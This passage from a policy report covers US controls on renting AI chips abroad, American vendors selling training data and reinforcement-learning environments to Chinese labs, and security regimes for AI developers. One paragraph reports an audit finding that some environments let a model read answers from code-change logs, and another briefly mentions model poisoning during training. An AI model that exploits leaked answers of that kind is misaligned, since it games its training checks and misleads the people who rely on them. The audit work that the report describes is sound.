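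The developer could turn to Chinese chips, but these are weaker and scarcer. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), the head of national security at Anthropic, gave senators estimates of the gap close to Feith's. Neither Chhabra nor Huang is neutral about how soon Chinese chips will catch up. Chhabra was arguing for strict controls and his company competes with Chinese labs, while Huang's company sells American chips. If the gap narrows, controls on renting will cost American companies more business and deny China less.

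The November rule also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. In the five countries with new licence requirements, companies with headquarters in the United States can still receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments, while a Singaporean cloud provider has to apply for one. The exemption may keep more chips under the control of companies that US officials can supervise, but it gives the host countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

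### Judging the cloud instead of the customer

Brackett argues that cloud policy should not start with geographic restrictions on access. A technology company's nationality reveals little about how well its service protects customers, but governments tend to judge by it because a headquarters address is easy to check. France's SecNumCloud certification scheme, for instance, includes limits on foreign ownership of cloud providers. Eight EU countries, including Ireland, Poland and the Netherlands, opposed extending such requirements across the union. An ownership limit alone could favour a badly secured French cloud over a well-secured American one.

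Brackett would give more weight to evidence that customers and governments can verify, such as attestation reports. Her brief also discusses "zero trust", in which a system keeps checking people after they log in. She compares this to an office where each room needs its own key, so that getting past the front desk doesn't give someone access to every room. Brackett acknowledges that the necessary hardware is not yet widely available or cost-effective.

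Supporters of access controls worry mainly about which customers a cloud should serve, whereas Brackett writes mostly about whether customers can trust a cloud. A well-secured data centre in Malaysia would protect a Chinese military laboratory's training run as effectively as anyone else's, and attestation cannot reveal who will use the finished weights.

Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China can close the gap in AI. China already has plenty of electricity and trained engineers, so on this view controls on computing power can do the most. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to supply its models to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act,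 welcomed the November rule as an important step in protecting America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Both sides could use continual checks. A provider could recheck a large customer's ownership and chip use every month, which would help it notice a takeover or a training run that had grown well beyond the original contract. It could use company registers and its own billing records, without seeing the customer's data.

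## Rules on selling training data abroad

The November rule makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent American chips overseas, but almost no law stops them from hiring American companies to build their training data. In September 2026 Dagher proposed banning such sales. Two House committees have since taken up the subject, but by early December the government had apparently not restricted the sales.

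### Why expert-made data is expensive

Developers used to improve chatbots largely by having workers read two answers and pick the better one. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature, calls such preferences "a crude signal" and reports that the data firm Surge AI paid its workers around $30 an hour. Training AI agents requires examples of whole jobs, from the first file to the finished report. Companies have records of this work, but few want to help an AI laboratory automate their business. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that laboratories therefore hire people who used to work at those companies. Mercor was paying such experts up to $200 an hour in 2025.

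Besides collecting expert examples, someone making a reinforcement-learning environment has to build the software in which the agent works and a "verifier", a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. Dagher reports that Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each constructing simulated firms for one set of tests. At $200 an hour and eight hours a day, those 1,280 to 2,560 working days would have cost about $2 million to $4 million, though many of the professionals probably earned less.

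The best-documented price comes from Epoch AI, a research group that interviewed 18 people in the industry. Dagher cites its estimate of about $300,000 for a realistic copy of a workplace that runs on Slack, a messaging service. Buyers pay four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive use of an environment, so exclusive use of this one would cost between $1.2 million and $1.5 million.

The market shares are less certain. Dagher writes that four US companies have more than 75 percent of the market, but attributes this only to "one industry count". A few firms do have very large revenues. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI $870 million. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, which summarised a financial document that The Information obtained. About two-thirds of Mercor's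 revenue goes to its contractors, so it is largely selling experts' time. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reported that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

Epoch AI concluded that the main difficulty in producing training data is maintaining quality as the work grows, because somebody has to manage the experts and check their work. Experts are not especially hard to find. A faulty verifier can reward the wrong behaviour and ruin a training run, so laboratories keep going back to suppliers they trust.

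### What the $500 million figure includes

Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the figure to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Nobody has published invoices or accounts that would confirm it. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that the figure covers data labelling broadly and that Forbes gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments. The figure also excludes purchases by smaller Chinese developers and everything the six laboratories buy in China.

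Divided equally, $500 million is about $83 million per laboratory. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimated that each leading AI laboratory was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such services, about twelve times as much.

Publicly reported sales by individual companies account for only a small part of the $500 million total. Roko's Basilisk reports that AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Chinese laboratories supplied about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. If slightly more than half of Mercor's half-year revenue came in that quarter, 2 percent was between $6 million and $7 million, or a little over $25 million at an annual rate. The two companies together would account for about 15 percent of the total. The rest would have to come from Surge, Turing and other sellers.

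Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for core high-end training data at between one and two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. That is hard to reconcile with the Forbes figure of $500 million. Both numbers could be right, but only if much of the $500 million pays for ordinary labelling.

The evidence that these sales happen is stronger than the evidence about their size. EconoTimes reports that on 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence varied, and ChinaTalk did not establish that all nine had sold environments, but it reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering.

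Mercor has published a test that suggests what such data can do. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. This is a seller's account of its own product, and it doesn't prove a sale to Alibaba, because anyone can download many of the Qwen models.

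Tencent's requests included data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, according to Roko's Basilisk. Cybersecurity data is an obvious concern for Washington, but ChinaTalk did not show that any reported sale covered cybersecurity or biology.

### What the Data Security Program covers

The United States already restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China. In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which declared foreign access to this data a national security threat. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president block certain foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The Justice Department then created the Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025. Its countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

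The program prohibits American companies from selling or licensing bulk personal data to those countries, or to companies that they or their nationals control. It also prohibits any deal that gives such buyers access to bulk genetic and related biological data. The program restricts other arrangements, such as hiring a supplier or an employee in China who could see the data, or taking investment from a Chinese company that would gain access to it. A company may go ahead with these only if it meets security requirements set by CISA.

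"Bulk" depends on how many Americans the data covers over twelve months. Above these numbers, the rules apply even if the seller has removed people's names or encrypted the records:

| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
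| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The rules apply to any amount of certain data about government staff or sensitive government sites. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A person who deliberately breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

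The program does not cover most specialised training data. Its prohibitions depend on whether data is "sensitive personal data" or relates to the government. Section 202.249 excludes from sensitive personal data any "data that does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret, so a dataset's value does not affect whether it is covered.

Suppose an American company sells a Chinese laboratory 12,000 patients' records to train a medical model. The sale is illegal because it exceeds the threshold for health data. If the company instead pays 50 doctors to invent 12,000 patients, write the correct diagnoses and build a program that grades the model's answers, it can sell the result freely. The patients don't exist, and the details of 50 doctors are far below any threshold that would normally apply. The second dataset could easily be more useful, since it includes expert answers and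 automatic grading.

The executive order warned that personal data could help foreign countries build AI. But it addressed information about Americans and covered little of the skills they can write down and sell.

### Dagher's proposal

Dagher wants a new executive order declaring that supplying AI development services to countries of concern is a national emergency. The Justice Department would then extend the Data Security Program to categories such as expert-written reasoning and reinforcement-learning environments. Officials would keep a list of Chinese AI developers, and American data vendors could not sell to any company on it.

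For every other customer, the vendor would have to find out who really owns the company and what the data will train, and would be liable for ignoring obvious warning signs. Dagher thinks these checks would be easier to enforce than similar ones on an AI company with millions of users, because a data vendor has only a handful of well-known customers. The rule would cover custom work but exempt publicly available environments and datasets.

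If the existing maximum penalty applied, a vendor that illegally sold $50 million worth of data could owe $100 million. US law also rewards people who report IEEPA violations with 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects, which in this case could be $10 million to $30 million. Tens of thousands of contractors work for these vendors, and some would notice who the client was and could report the sale.

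A year earlier, Hovde, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested a lighter approach in which the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor the international data-labelling business, including foreign investment in American vendors. Monitoring would not stop a sale, but it might reveal a risk that Dagher's ban would miss, since an investor with a seat on a vendor's board could learn a great deal without buying a dataset.

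### Copying and resale

A ban on selling data is harder to enforce than a ban on selling chips because a buyer can easily copy data. Once a Chinese laboratory has one copy of a training environment, blocking further sales of it achieves little. A stolen copy would have the same effect as a sold one, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes the Mercor breach as a threat to America's advantage in specialised data.

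Dagher's best answer is that laboratories order repeatedly. They train a model, find what it still does badly and return for new tasks aimed at those weaknesses. A leaked dataset cannot supply these new tasks. Vendors could also keep environments on their own servers and let the customer's model connect to them, so the customer never receives the full software. But laboratories would then have to connect unfinished models to a supplier's machines, which many would dislike.

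Resale is a more serious problem for ready-made data. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. A company in Singapore could buy one for an apparently ordinary project and pass it on. Dagher's rule could copy a partial remedy from the existing program, which requires an American who sells bulk personal data to any foreign buyer to contractually bar that buyer from reselling it to a country of concern, and to report known or suspected breaches within 14 days. Vendors could also give each buyer a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the original customer.

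*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to attract Chinese developers. Under the present program, an overseas branch of an American company counts as American, but a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary generally does not. American managers still may not knowingly direct a subsidiary's prohibited deals. These restrictions would not apply to a truly independent foreign company. Australia-based Appen, one of the oldest data-labelling firms, was increasingly serving Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo.

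### Free-speech limits

The Berman Amendment to IEEPA could defeat parts of the proposal. The amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

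Dagher tries to avoid the exception by regulating a service, since building a simulated bank to a customer's order looks more like consulting than publishing. In its current program, the Justice Department similarly limits the exception to expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. The software in a reinforcement-learning environment fits the excluded category fairly well.

A finished collection of essays in which experts explain how they would handle a lawsuit or a diagnosis is much closer to a book. Calling its sale a service is less convincing if the vendor wrote it for no specific customer and offers it to everyone at the same price. The legal argument is therefore weakest for standardised datasets, which are also the easiest to resell. This would be a significant gap in the rules, because Forbes reported that ready-made data may save Chinese laboratories time in testing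 training methods.

Limits on selling training data could also face challenges under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of information about doctors' prescriptions, and treated that information as speech. Courts usually defer more to the government on national security and foreign trade, but a rule that restricted sales to particular named customers and exempted public datasets would still be easier to defend than one covering all data that could be used to train a model.

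That exemption protects universities and open-source developers, who could keep publishing environments without checking who downloads them. It also lets Chinese laboratories use whatever these groups publish. Vendors are unlikely to give away their best work to get around a ban, since they make their money by selling it.

### Whether Chinese laboratories could replace the supply

Dagher relies partly on Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. The blogger bayesiansapien (2026), in notes on the visit, adds that the laboratories tended to build their own environments because local suppliers were of poor quality.

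Investors have since put a lot of money into the problem. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba and Tencent were said to be among the investors. The article puts the Chinese boom six months to a year behind the American one. Sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a single record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a complicated job recorded from start to finish.

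On 3 June, China's National Data Administration called for specialists to do more work on AI training data, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Platforms owned by Alibaba and ByteDance pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, though a task can take hours. China has enough experts for this work, and they cost less than American ones.

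Data quality remains the weak point, as Epoch AI's interviews would suggest. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the final workers received only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Suppliers prepared the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest. Large buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data does not. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) found similar problems in environments that the electronics company Xiaomi made public. Two-thirds leaked information through logs of code changes, which can let a model find the answer without doing the task.

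A sales ban would therefore probably have the most effect in its first year or two, while Chinese suppliers are still learning quality control, and less each year as they improve. It would raise Chinese laboratories' costs and take up their engineers' time, and some laboratories would train more on American models' answers, the practice US agencies condemned in their September advisory. These judgements rest on interviews and press reports, because nobody has measured how a Chinese model performs with and without American data.

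### The vendors and their critics

On 20 November, the House committees on China and on homeland security announced a joint report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, but its third finding includes the claim that American firms are helping to supply the data those models train on.

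Scale AI wants its competitors to stop selling training data to Chinese laboratories. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) wrote for the company on 5 December that it has long refused to sell data to these laboratories or train models for them, and has turned down revenue as a result. He argued that training data contains the knowledge of the experts who made it and shows where American AI is heading. He welcomed the committees' recommendation that Congress examine the sales.

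Scale has a commercial interest in a ban, which would cost it nothing, take customers from its rivals and make its own policy look farsighted to the Pentagon. It was seeking the Pentagon's business at a defence conference that same weekend. The argument may still be right, because a vendor that has spent years finding weaknesses in American models learns which tasks are worth building, and could use that knowledge for a Chinese customer without handing over anyone's files.

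Mercor has received the most criticism. The founders of Scale and Ali Ansari, who runs the competing data company Micro1, attacked its Chinese business, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1 percent of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

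Mercor's Chinese sales may not have fallen, even though the new percentage is lower than the 2 percent reported for the second quarter. The company expected to reach annual revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, and 1 percent of that is $28 million, close to what 2 percent amounted to in the spring. The percentage mostly shows that Mercor could afford to stop these sales, and the data could still matter a great deal to the laboratory that gets it.

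Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a company doing business with the US government should not also help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI" (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not respond to requests for comment.

McCaul's condition would be simpler to impose than Dagher's ban, because the government would be choosing its own suppliers and would not need to declare an emergency. But the condition would influence only vendors that want federal work. Mercor could give up its Chinese customers at little cost, whereas AfterQuery might prefer to keep $50 million a year and leave government contracts to Scale.

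### China's objections and its own controls

*Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, answered McCaul on 1 September. It described the trade as an ordinary exchange in which American firms provide expert work and Chinese firms provide cheap basic labelling and knowledge of local languages. It argued that if politicians can use government contracts to dictate whom a company serves, foreign customers will worry that the company may drop them next. It also claimed that American restrictions make China more determined to rely on itself.

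The point about customers is stronger, particularly for vendors that hope to expand in Asia. The claim about self-reliance is only partly convincing, because Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly investing in Chinese suppliers while American data was still freely for sale. A ban might speed up that existing effort. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported in July that China's commerce ministry has also accused American companies of training on Chinese models' answers.

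China may also restrict exports of training data. Dagher cites reports that the commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limiting transfers of their key training data abroad. China already requires a security review before companies send what it classifies as "important data" out of the country. A rule for AI developers would also cover commercially or strategically important datasets, even if they contain nothing about Chinese citizens. The American program leaves out this kind of data.

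At the same time, the National Data Administration wants other countries to use Chinese data. In June it published a plan to build high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields and share them abroad, according to the newsletter Forward Future. The two policies are compatible if officials keep the most valuable data in China and promote the rest. American developers could then find plenty of Chinese-language data to download but have no easy way to tell what the publishers had held back.

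## Security requirements for AI developers and cloud providers

Export controls limit who may buy or rent American chips, and Dagher's ban would do the same for training data. Neither requires companies to protect the data and models they keep. In the United States, companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to do so, unless they work for the government.

### Why a company may spend too little

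In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on security. Spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. If a company spends z dollars on security, suppose its chance of a breach is:

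0.2 ÷ (1 + z/100,000).

With no spending, the chance is 20 percent. The first $100,000 halves it, and halving it again takes another $200,000. If a breach would cost L dollars, the company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

z + L × 0.2 ÷ (1 + z/100,000).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest point:

z = 100,000 × (√(0.2 × L ÷ 100,000) − 1).

A company that would lose $10 million from a breach should therefore spend 100,000 × (√20 − 1), or about $347,000, on security. If the breach would also do $90 million of harm to others, perhaps because a foreign military gets the stolen model, using the full $100 million in the formula raises the best amount to 100,000 × (√200 − 1), or about $1.31 million.

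| | Company counts only its own loss | Company counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $347,000 | $1,314,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Company's expected loss | $447,000 | $141,000 |
| Expected loss to others | $4,025,000 | $1,273,000 |
| Total cost | $4,819,000 | $2,728,000 |

The extra $967,000 of spending saves the company about $306,000 and everyone else about $2.75 million. Economists call the harm to others an external cost, and a company can ignore it and still manage its own money well.

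A government could require $1.31 million worth of protection if it knew which measures to ask for. It could also make the company liable for the harm to others, but a startup worth $20 million cannot lose more than that, so in this example it would stop spending on security at about $532,000. The victims of espionage may also never learn whose breach hurt them. A subsidy avoids both problems but would have to be large. Once the company has spent $1.31 million, another dollar saves it only 10 cents, so the government would have to cover 90 percent of the cost.

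No company knows its own curve, and nobody has a good estimate of what a stolen AI model would cost the public, so the model is little help in estimating the size of the gap. It also covers only one company, although the LiteLLM attack reached thousands through shared software, and it leaves out the time that security measures take from researchers. Its smooth curve suits criminals, who tend to move on to easier targets. A foreign intelligence service may keep trying until it finds a remaining weakness, so the first million dollars might add very little protection.

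Leading AI developers have their own reasons to invest in security. Their models are valuable to them, they have money and expertise, and several have published plans to strengthen their security as their models become more capable. If others stood to lose only as much as the company itself, the best sum in the example would be $532,000, and the case for intervening would be weaker. But these companies are competing with each other. A developer that delays a model to improve its security may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its published plans are not legally binding.

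### What happened in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how the United States has made other industries take security seriously. It reports seven cases but lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence contracts, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards. The study also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held in early 2025. Few worked at AI laboratories, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

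The study examines compliance regimes, which combine security requirements with the checks and penalties that make companies meet them. All the cases had four elements to some degree: a lead body with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a means of enforcement. Where one was weak, more companies failed to comply. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes kept attackers out because there was too little public data on breaches.

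The electricity grid shows the importance of legal authority to enforce standards. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario blacked out more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then formed a body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary standards for utilities. Some utilities did not follow them fully, and because utilities share power, one that neglects its equipment can destabilise its neighbours. After the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, NERC asked Congress for help, and a 2005 law let it penalise utilities. The standards still had gaps in 2019, when government auditors found that NERC's cybersecurity rules did not fully cover the practices a leading standards body recommended.

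In health care, the regulator had the legal authority to enforce security rules but too few people to do it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers more than a million doctors, insurers and other organisations. In the early years, the health department mostly let them assess themselves. When it started auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic protection for electronic records. Yet its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. At one point it had just 60 investigators, each responsible for more than 16,000 organisations on average. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that its audits were still too narrow to judge whether records were safe.

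CISA can no longer enforce security rules for high-risk chemical plants because the law authorizing the rules expired in 2023. A regulator of frontier AI developers would have far fewer companies to inspect, but it could lose its authority the same way.

### Matching the rules to the company

Mitch and colleagues also conclude that requirements should be proportionate to the risk a company poses and to what it can manage. A regulator can sort companies into tiers, or let them choose how to reach a required result. For example, a university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building could control access to that building without fencing the whole campus.

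Flexible rules are not always easier for small companies. A company without a security department can follow a rule that specifies which kind of encryption to use, even if it is inconvenient. Complying with a rule to "prevent theft" requires somebody who can assess the threats, design a defence and persuade an auditor that it will work. This is why small health-care providers struggled with the risk assessments HIPAA required. The fairest arrangement for startups may therefore be a short list of specific basic measures, with the flexible and demanding rules reserved for the largest developers.

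### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to improve security at AI developers. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
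| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

Under the first option, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would sort developers by the computing power they use to train a model. Developers using more than 10^26 operations (about 32,000 chips for 90 days, in the earlier example) would have to show that they could withstand state attackers, and government specialists would try to break in. Those using between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would have a yearly audit. Those using less would register their models, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. All developers would have to report significant incidents within 72 hours.

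Fines would start at $100,000 and could exceed $10 million, with a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. At 2 percent, the cap would be $100,000 for a startup with $5 million in revenue, equal to the smallest fine, and $1 billion for a company with $50 billion. The cap protects small companies well, but the registration requirement seems to have no lower limit, so it might apply to a student's experiment. Computing power is also a poor indicator of who holds valuable data. Mercor, for example, could lose a laboratory's most expensive training material without ever having trained a large model.

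The second option would extend the approval process for federal cloud services to AI developers. It could start sooner because the government can write it into purchasing rules without a new law. But if the requirements were too strict, some developers would give up government work, and their security would not improve.

An industry body could probably write more practical standards than an agency and update them faster, but it would have trouble punishing members that ignored them, as NERC did before 2005. Its certificates would also be unreliable if its tests were weak. In the payment card industry, some of the tools used to scan merchants' systems missed known flaws, and merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates.

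The fourth option relies on companies to protect themselves, while the government shares intelligence, helps write standards and offers to test defences or vet staff. Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous advanced AI is likely to be. If a stolen model could help cause a catastrophe, the burden of the first option may be justified, but people who expect less serious harm can reasonably prefer a less burdensome one.

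### Five levels of security

Any of these options needs a way to say how much security is enough. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. They identified 38 different ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which attackers could manage each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop:

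| Level | Attacks the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The top two levels differ in how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. For SL5, Nevo and colleagues had in mind an operation with around a thousand experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to succeed. They thought a developer would need help from national security agencies to resist it.

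The levels have since become a common vocabulary, and some leading developers refer to the 2024 report in their own security plans. Mitch and colleagues would model basic legal requirements on SL3 and expect SL5 from developers whose models handle secret government data. In May 2026 the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* began to turn the top level into requirements for data centres. It calls for standards that are specific to AI work and preserve productivity, because measures that greatly slow research are unlikely to last in a competitive industry.

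RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to the know-how behind AI systems and lists 44 ways to steal it. This knowledge is harder to protect than model weights because a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

A developer can keep a finished training dataset on a few closely guarded servers, much as it would keep model weights. But the experts and contractors who make the data have to see it, and they know which tasks the developer found worth paying for. A developer could reach a high security level for its weights while its data supplier remained at SL1 or SL2.

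### FedRAMP, CMMC and the European code

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, checks cloud services before federal agencies use them. Services fall into low, moderate and high levels, depending on how much damage a breach could do. An accredited outside assessor examines the service, and the provider must then keep scanning for flaws and fixing them. A provider that falls behind can lose its authorisation.

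FedRAMP has had trouble keeping up with demand. Auditors reported in January 2024 that some agencies had used services that lacked authorisation because of delays. Authorised services are also not always safe from state hackers. Microsoft's Exchange Online had FedRAMP authorisation when hackers linked to China read State Department email in 2023.

FedRAMP also has a gap in its coverage of AI. Federal agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues point out that the developers do not have to apply all the same controls to the systems on which they build those models. If someone poisoned a model during training, the approved cloud would still run the poisoned version.

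The Defense Department's standard for contractors is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors used to certify themselves, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that they did not consistently use the required protections. Some had no multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors therefore now need an outside assessment. The lowest of CMMC's three levels covers basic measures, the middle one has 110 requirements for protecting sensitive unclassified information, and the highest adds 24 aimed at more capable attackers. Government assessors check compliance at that level.

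CMMC protects the government's information, so a developer could do its Pentagon work on a small certified network and keep its commercial models and training data on an uncertified one. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. How much the framework helps will depend on whether it covers the developer's training systems as well as the product.

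The European Union's approach is closer to RAND's first option. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is one voluntary way for developers to meet this requirement. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which roughly matches SL3. They don't have to apply these protections to a model weaker than one anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

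None of these standards would reliably stop a determined state. Auditors usually check for known weaknesses, while a state can use flaws nobody has reported, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. Standards written for office networks also give little guidance on securing a cluster of many thousands of chips where hundreds of researchers need to work with the model. The basic measures are still worth requiring because many of the leaks and thefts described earlier began with an exposed key or a mistaken setting, which a state will also exploit.

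### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 comes closest to RAND's fourth option. It gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. Besides the staff vetting and joint exercises mentioned earlier, the partnerships may include threat intelligence, help against distillation and joint research that companies "cannot undertake alone". The memorandum compares the technical support to what defence contractors already get. It does not require companies to join these partnerships or reach a particular level of security.

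The government would also build highly secure AI computing facilities for the military and intelligence agencies, if Congress provided the money. A roadmap for these facilities was due by 3 September, under a separate 90-day deadline.

Two other provisions could become binding through contracts. The memorandum orders a strategy that sets basic AI security practices for national security agencies, also within 120 days, but sets no publication date. It also says that no company or adversary may be able to switch off, degrade or substantially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that these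 policies will become contract requirements.

The approval rule would protect agencies from a hacker or a hostile supplier that alters a model. It could also delay an urgent security fix that changes the model substantially, because an official would have to approve it first. The contract terms will need a fast procedure for emergencies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had earlier called for monitoring of the data-labelling business, welcomed the memorandum. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* praises it for modernising defence and intelligence institutions. The privacy group EPIC opposed it, mainly because of how agencies might use AI. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

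Critics have also questioned who checks the government's judgements. Executive Order 14409, signed three days before the memorandum, created a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order has no public criteria for choosing partners. It proposes that independent research centres carry out the assessments and the agencies keep the final decision, as in FedRAMP. Published criteria would also show outsiders whether a partner's security is considered, which matters because every partner with early access is another possible target.

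### Whether AI should be critical infrastructure

The US government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and communications. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation called for adding AI to the list. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the group's proposed sector would include frontier models and their weights, AI chips, data centres and the services people use to access the models. CISA would lead the government's work on cyber threats to the sector.

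Supporters of designation argue that banks, utilities and government offices increasingly depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt many services at once. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), adds that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US infrastructure faster than safeguards are improving. Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, such as security software, warnings about current threats and assistance after an attack. Small companies that cannot afford their own specialists might gain most.

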